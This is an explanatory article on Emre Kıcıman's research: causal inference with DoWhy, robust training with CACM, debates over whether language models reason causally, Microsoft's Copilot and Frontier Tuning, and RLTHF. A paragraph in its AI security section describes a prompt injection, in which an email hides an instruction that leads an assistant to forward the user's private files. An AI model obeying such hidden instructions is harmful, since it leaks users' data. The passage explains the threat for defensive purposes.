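The last step is to try to refute the estimate. In a placebo test, DoWhy replaces the treatment with a random variable, as if a coin toss decided each student's tutoring record. The coin cannot affect the final, so the estimated effect should fall to about zero. In the example it does, because about 55% of the students who failed the midterm pass the final whichever way the coin lands, as do about 82% of those who passed the midterm. If the estimate stayed near 14 points, the analysis would contain an error.

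An estimate can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose the analyst had forgotten about the midterm and concluded that tutoring lowers the pass rate by 5.8 points. When the coin toss replaces tutoring, about 71% of students pass whether their coin lands heads or tails. The estimated effect is again about zero because a random coin has no confounders, so the wrong analysis passes the test too.

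Another test adds an invented confounder to see how strong it must be to change the result. Suppose motivation raises a student's chance of passing by 28 points, and that in both midterm groups the share of motivated students is 50 points higher among those who took tutoring. Motivation would then account for 0.5 × 28 = 14 points, which is all of the estimated effect. The test shows how much hidden confounding the estimate could withstand, but judging whether that much exists requires knowledge of the students.

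In a second paper on DoWhy, Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) give an example of an error that can't be detected from the data. A treatment works by changing a middle variable, which in turn changes the outcome. An analyst who mistakes the middle variable for a confounder and adjusts for it gets a precise estimate of zero, although the true effect is 9 according to the equations in the paper's appendix. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and only an experiment or outside knowledge could correct it.

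DoWhy depends on users who can draw a reasonable causal graph, and Sharma and colleagues found that many could not. Experts in a subject often struggled to decide which factors to include, and some confused correlation with causation. It is also unclear what to do when an estimate passes some tests and fails others.

The library still spread quickly. It had 31 contributors in 2020 and more than 300,000 downloads by 2021. *DoWhy-GCM* (2022) extended it to graphical causal models, which describe how each variable arises from its causes. The paper cites a method for tracing unusual events to their root cause, a problem close to the one Kıcıman had worked on with Pinpoint.

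DoWhy has since moved into PyWhy, an open-source collection of tools for causal machine learning. According to *Causal Reasoning in Software Quality Assurance* (2024), a review of research in that field, PyWhy also includes EconML and causal-learn, a library for inferring the causal graph from data. Among the reviewed studies, DoWhy was the most common tool for estimating effects, though only five used it.

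### Why one training rule does not fit every change

Kıcıman and Sharma also used causal graphs to study why machine learning models fail in new settings. In the interview, Kıcıman gave the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, it may learn to recognise the background and then mislabel a cow at the beach.

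Researchers had developed many training methods to prevent this, but each worked on some kinds of change and failed on others. Many of these methods add a constraint to training that limits how the model's internal description of a picture may vary with an irrelevant feature, such as colour. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) explained the mixed results by proving that no single constraint of this kind is right for every dataset.

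The right constraint depends on how the feature came to be linked with the correct label. Suppose the label influences the colour, so that most pictures of one digit are red and most of another are green. If a model removed all information about colour from its description of a picture, it would also have to discard information about the digit. Instead, the description should not vary with colour among pictures with the same label. But if some third factor influences both colour and label, this constraint is wrong, and the description should be independent of colour overall. A method that always applies the same constraint must therefore fail in one of these cases.

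Their own method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), requires the user to specify how each irrelevant feature is related to the label. It then derives the right constraints from the causal graph and penalises the model during training for breaking them. Kaur and colleagues compared it with 15 other methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of toys (small NORB) and pictures of birds (Waterbirds), changing one feature in some tests and two in others.

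| Test | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour changed | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits, rotation changed | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits, both changed | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys, lighting changed | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys, viewing angle changed | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys, both changed | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds, background changed (worst group) | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds, background and weather changed (worst group) | 64.7% | 70.5% |

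CACM made the most difference where the feature was linked to the label, as colour and lighting were. It made almost no difference for rotation and viewing angle, which had no such link and which several existing methods already handled correctly. On the digits with both changes, the best result was 54.1%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The causal information itself seems to have mattered, since accuracy on the toys with both changes fell from 69.6% to 65.1% when Kaur and colleagues deliberately swapped the roles of lighting and viewing angle. However, they tuned all the methods on data resembling the final test, which someone preparing a model for an unknown setting would not have. CACM also cannot remove the influence of an unrecorded irrelevant feature, and in most cases a person has to specify how the features and labels are related.

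Kaur and colleagues published a demonstration of CACM in DoWhy. In the interview, Kıcıman said he was also working with Ranveer Chandra's group at Microsoft to use the method to estimate the carbon in farm soil from satellite images. Measuring soil carbon normally requires sending samples to a laboratory, which is too expensive to do regularly. He was excited about the project but said it was still under way.

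## Language models, AI security and his present post

DoWhy users must supply a causal graph before they can begin an analysis, and many struggled to draw one. In 2023 Kıcıman and Sharma, with Robert Ness and Chenhao Tan, reported that large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, could help. Their paper, "Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models", appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, according to the bibliography of *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

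Both men discussed the work in June 2023 on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast. Sharma said he had been "quite smug" when ChatGPT appeared, because he thought causal questions required data from interventions and language models only had text. He asked ChatGPT whether smoking causes lung cancer, then whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it got both right. Kıcıman had begun to reconsider before he used GPT-4, after reading research showing that the transformer, the design behind these models, could in principle represent any computer program. He could no longer rule out that a model had learned to reason about causes, though the research did not show that one had.

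### What the 2023 paper tested

One set of experiments concerned causal discovery, the task of working out which variables influence which others. Conventional algorithms look for patterns of statistical independence in data. They usually leave the direction of some causal links undecided, and an expert has to determine it. Altitude and temperature, for example, would be correlated whichever one caused the other.

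Kıcıman and his co-authors gave the model only the names of the variables, without measurements, and asked which causal direction was more likely. He said on the podcast that this beat the best data-based methods. He added that the two approaches were doing different tasks, because an algorithm can analyse a phenomenon that nobody has studied or named, and he did not expect a language model to know the causes of such a phenomenon.

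Telling the model that it was an expert in causal reasoning raised accuracy by five percentage points. Asking it to choose between two directions worked better than asking about each separately.

Other experiments concerned actual causality, or what caused a particular event. A cause is necessary if the event would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have brought about the event whatever else happened. In Sharma's example, Alice catches a ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Her catch was not necessary to save the window, because the wall would have stopped the ball, but it was sufficient, because the window would have survived even if the wall had collapsed.

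Researchers had collected many such stories to expose problems in definitions of causation. GPT-4 classified the causes correctly about 86% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did poorly. Since the stories were well known, GPT-4 might have memorised the answers. Kıcıman and his colleagues therefore wrote new ones, set in a laboratory with test tubes instead of balls, and got the same result. They also tested whether the models had memorised the existing datasets, and removed words from questions to see whether only the important ones affected the answers.

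Some errors came from ambiguous questions. The model gave the "wrong" direction for ozone and radiation, but the right direction depends on where the ozone is. In the stratosphere, ozone reduces the radiation that reaches the ground, while near the ground, sunlight helps form ozone. When the researchers asked whether the question was ambiguous, the model explained the difference.

Kıcıman's main claim was that software could now supply common sense and specialist knowledge that previously had to come from a person. Sharma suggested giving a model a system's documentation and asking it for a first draft of the causal graph. The model could also propose a variable that could not possibly affect the outcome, which an analyst could use to check an estimate. This would help with two of DoWhy's hardest steps, but an expert would still have to check the draft. In his abstract for MIT LIDS's *AI4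 Society Seminar* (2026), Kıcıman likewise says that language models reduce the effort and error of causal analysis but do not replace experts.

### Do the models only repeat what they have read?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models cannot be causal and only recite causal statements from their training text. They start from a theorem that observational data cannot settle causal questions without further assumptions. Text can supply many of these assumptions because people have already written them down.

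They illustrate the point with a real correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth probably confounds. No one could identify wealth as the confounder from the chocolate and prize figures alone, but a model trained on text that says wealth explains both can give the right answer without analysing any data.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this happens whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly. They concede that two of the three steps needed to prove it are infeasible or "fiendishly difficult", so the claim in their title is stronger than their evidence supports.

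One result from their own tests is hard to explain by recitation. They gave models chains of causes with invented names such as "quab" and "blaong" and asked what followed. Without worked examples, GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. No training text could have contained facts about quabs, so GPT-4 must have used the information in the question. But the chains had only two links, and following them is much easier than working out causes in an unfamiliar situation.

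GPT-4 did worse when asked to reconstruct known causal graphs. Zečević and colleagues tested it on five graphs, and it scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on a measure that equals 1 when a model finds every correct arrow and adds no false ones. These scores may be consistent with the better results Kıcıman reported, because deciding whether two variables are linked at all is harder than choosing the direction of a known link.

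Zečević and colleagues say their findings complement Kıcıman's, but they object to one of the datasets used to support such claims, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. Its compilers did not guarantee that all 108 answers were correct. One pair is the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk. A model can get this right by knowing that the protein content of milk does not affect the date, so a high score is weak evidence of causal understanding.

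Kıcıman accepted much of this on the podcast. He said the discovery experiments were deliberately designed to draw on knowledge the model had already learned, and could not show how likely it was to have memorised any given fact. They tested whether it could use a fact it had seen, perhaps in a table or a graph, to correctly answer a question in ordinary language. Recalling what experts have written is useful in itself for drafting a causal graph, but the objection matters more when nobody has yet written down the answer.

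In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to test this with new material. They collected BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January and April 2024, after the models' training data ended, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into questions about cause and effect. The hard version included false causal claims meant to mislead. The team compared the results with those on three earlier question sets, COPA, e-CARE and the ChatGPT-generated CausalNet.

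| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | New questions, easy | New questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues concluded that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot reason their way to new knowledge as people do. The drop in performance on the new questions is large and affects every model, but those questions were also written by a different method and may be harder. Testing the models on questions written the same way from older articles would have separated the effect of freshness from that of difficulty.

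Chi and colleagues also report a statistical check that the new material was unfamiliar to the models, but they seem to have misinterpreted the result. The new text was less surprising to the models than the old, which is normally a sign of familiarity. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new.

All these models are now several generations old. *CausalFlip* (2026) again warned that models can often score well on traditional benchmarks by using associations between words. It tests them on confounders, chains of causes, and colliders, in which two causes share an effect. *METER* (2026) excluded questions that models could answer without reading the accompanying text, which makes recall a less likely explanation for correct answers. The models it tested were easily distracted by irrelevant details when looking for causes. On harder questions, about interventions and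 what would have happened otherwise, their answers were often unfaithful to the text.

This suggests that by early 2026 models' unreliable use of the information they were given was a bigger problem than a lack of causal knowledge. Both studies came out by April 2026, so neither tested the strongest models released since then.

### AI security

In his interview with Gehrke for Microsoft Research, Kıcıman traced his work on the security of AI systems to his interest in social data. He said that this interest had led him both to causal inference and to concern about how AI would affect society. That concern led him to ask whether new AI systems were giving attackers new ways in.

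Part of this work deals with hostile instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. The model receives both its instructions and its reading material as text, and can confuse the two. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise an email in which the sender has hidden a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's private files. If the assistant follows that instruction, it leaks the files without anyone breaking into the computer. Defences are meant to help the model distinguish the user's instructions from the content it is supposed to process.

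### From AI for Industry to Frontier Tuning

Kıcıman's job title differs between sources, mostly because he has been promoted. Older biographies list him as a principal researcher. He was a Senior Principal Researcher when he gave the University of Illinois' *Plenary Talk* in February 2023, and still had that title when he appeared on the podcast that June. By the time of the interview with Gehrke, he was Senior Principal Research Manager and led the AI for Industry research team in Redmond. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning Research and Applied Science* lists his current title as Partner Research Manager. The biography for his March 2026 talk at MIT LIDS also lists him as Head of Research for Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning.

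*Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) announced the Copilot Tuning service in May 2025. The service uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular task or organisation. A general model may lack information about a company's terminology, procedures or style, and fine-tuning one is usually slow and complicated. Microsoft describes the service as a way for organisations to build AI agents for specific, repeatable tasks.

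The research group behind it had been renamed Frontier Tuning Research by July 2026. According to Microsoft Research's *Frontier Tuning Research* (2025), the group concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving feedback. It aims for AI systems to learn how an organisation works while respecting the organisation's rules about who may see what.

### RLTHF: deciding what people should label

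Human feedback is expensive, and a company may not let outsiders see the documents that the feedback concerns. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which Kıcıman co-wrote, describes a way to use less feedback, called Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback. The data are pairs of answers to the same request, and the task is to label the better answer in each pair.

A general language model first labels every pair. The researchers then train a second model, called a reward model, on those labels. It gives each answer a score, r, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

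P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 88% if A scores two points more, and 12% if A scores two points less.

Next, RLTHF ranks all the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the original label. Suppose the language model labeled A as the better answer. If A also scores much higher than B, the label fits the general pattern in the data and is probably right, but if A scores much lower, the label is probably wrong. If the scores are close, the reward model doesn't strongly favor either answer.

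RLTHF uses sharp bends in the ranked scores to set its cutoffs. If the upper bend is at +2, it keeps the labels scored above that point and automatically reverses those below −2. Human annotators start with the pairs near −2, where mistakes are common but automatic correction is less safe. They skip the large middle group, where the labels are right slightly more than half the time.

The researchers then train a new reward model on the trusted labels and the human ones. They repeat the human labels, typically four times, so that the far more numerous automatic labels do not outweigh them. They also leave out many of the uncertain pairs. The new model produces a new ranking, which exposes other mistakes for people to correct. To save more labour, RLTHF runs this process on a random part of the data and uses the final reward model to label the rest.

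Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Using a quarter of the data, RLTHF raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the labels that full human annotation would need. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels.

The human labels were essential, but not enough on their own. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. With the labels but without the repetition and the removal of uncertain pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

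The researchers also trained language models on the resulting data and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model without this training. The table shows how often Claude preferred the trained model's answers.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
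| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human labelling, and Xu and colleagues think this is because it filters out inconsistent human judgements. The saving in labour is the firmer result, because the gap in performance is only two or three points and an AI model was the judge. However, the researchers took the human labels from existing datasets, so the test does not show how well the method works with a company's own specialists, who may disagree about what a good answer is.

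### Frontier Tuning as a product

In June 2026 Microsoft introduced a broader service for tuning agents on a company's work. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) explains that the agents practise on simulated versions of the company's tools, so their mistakes do not affect real operations. Because a tuned model might reveal something from a document that its user is not allowed to open, Microsoft restricts each model to people who already had access to the data used to tune it.

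The service began as a private preview, which Microsoft expanded in November 2026. Early customers included the accountancy firm EY and the publisher Pearson. Microsoft's human resources department reported that the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 13% to 87%. The department did not describe the tasks or say what else had changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tuning.
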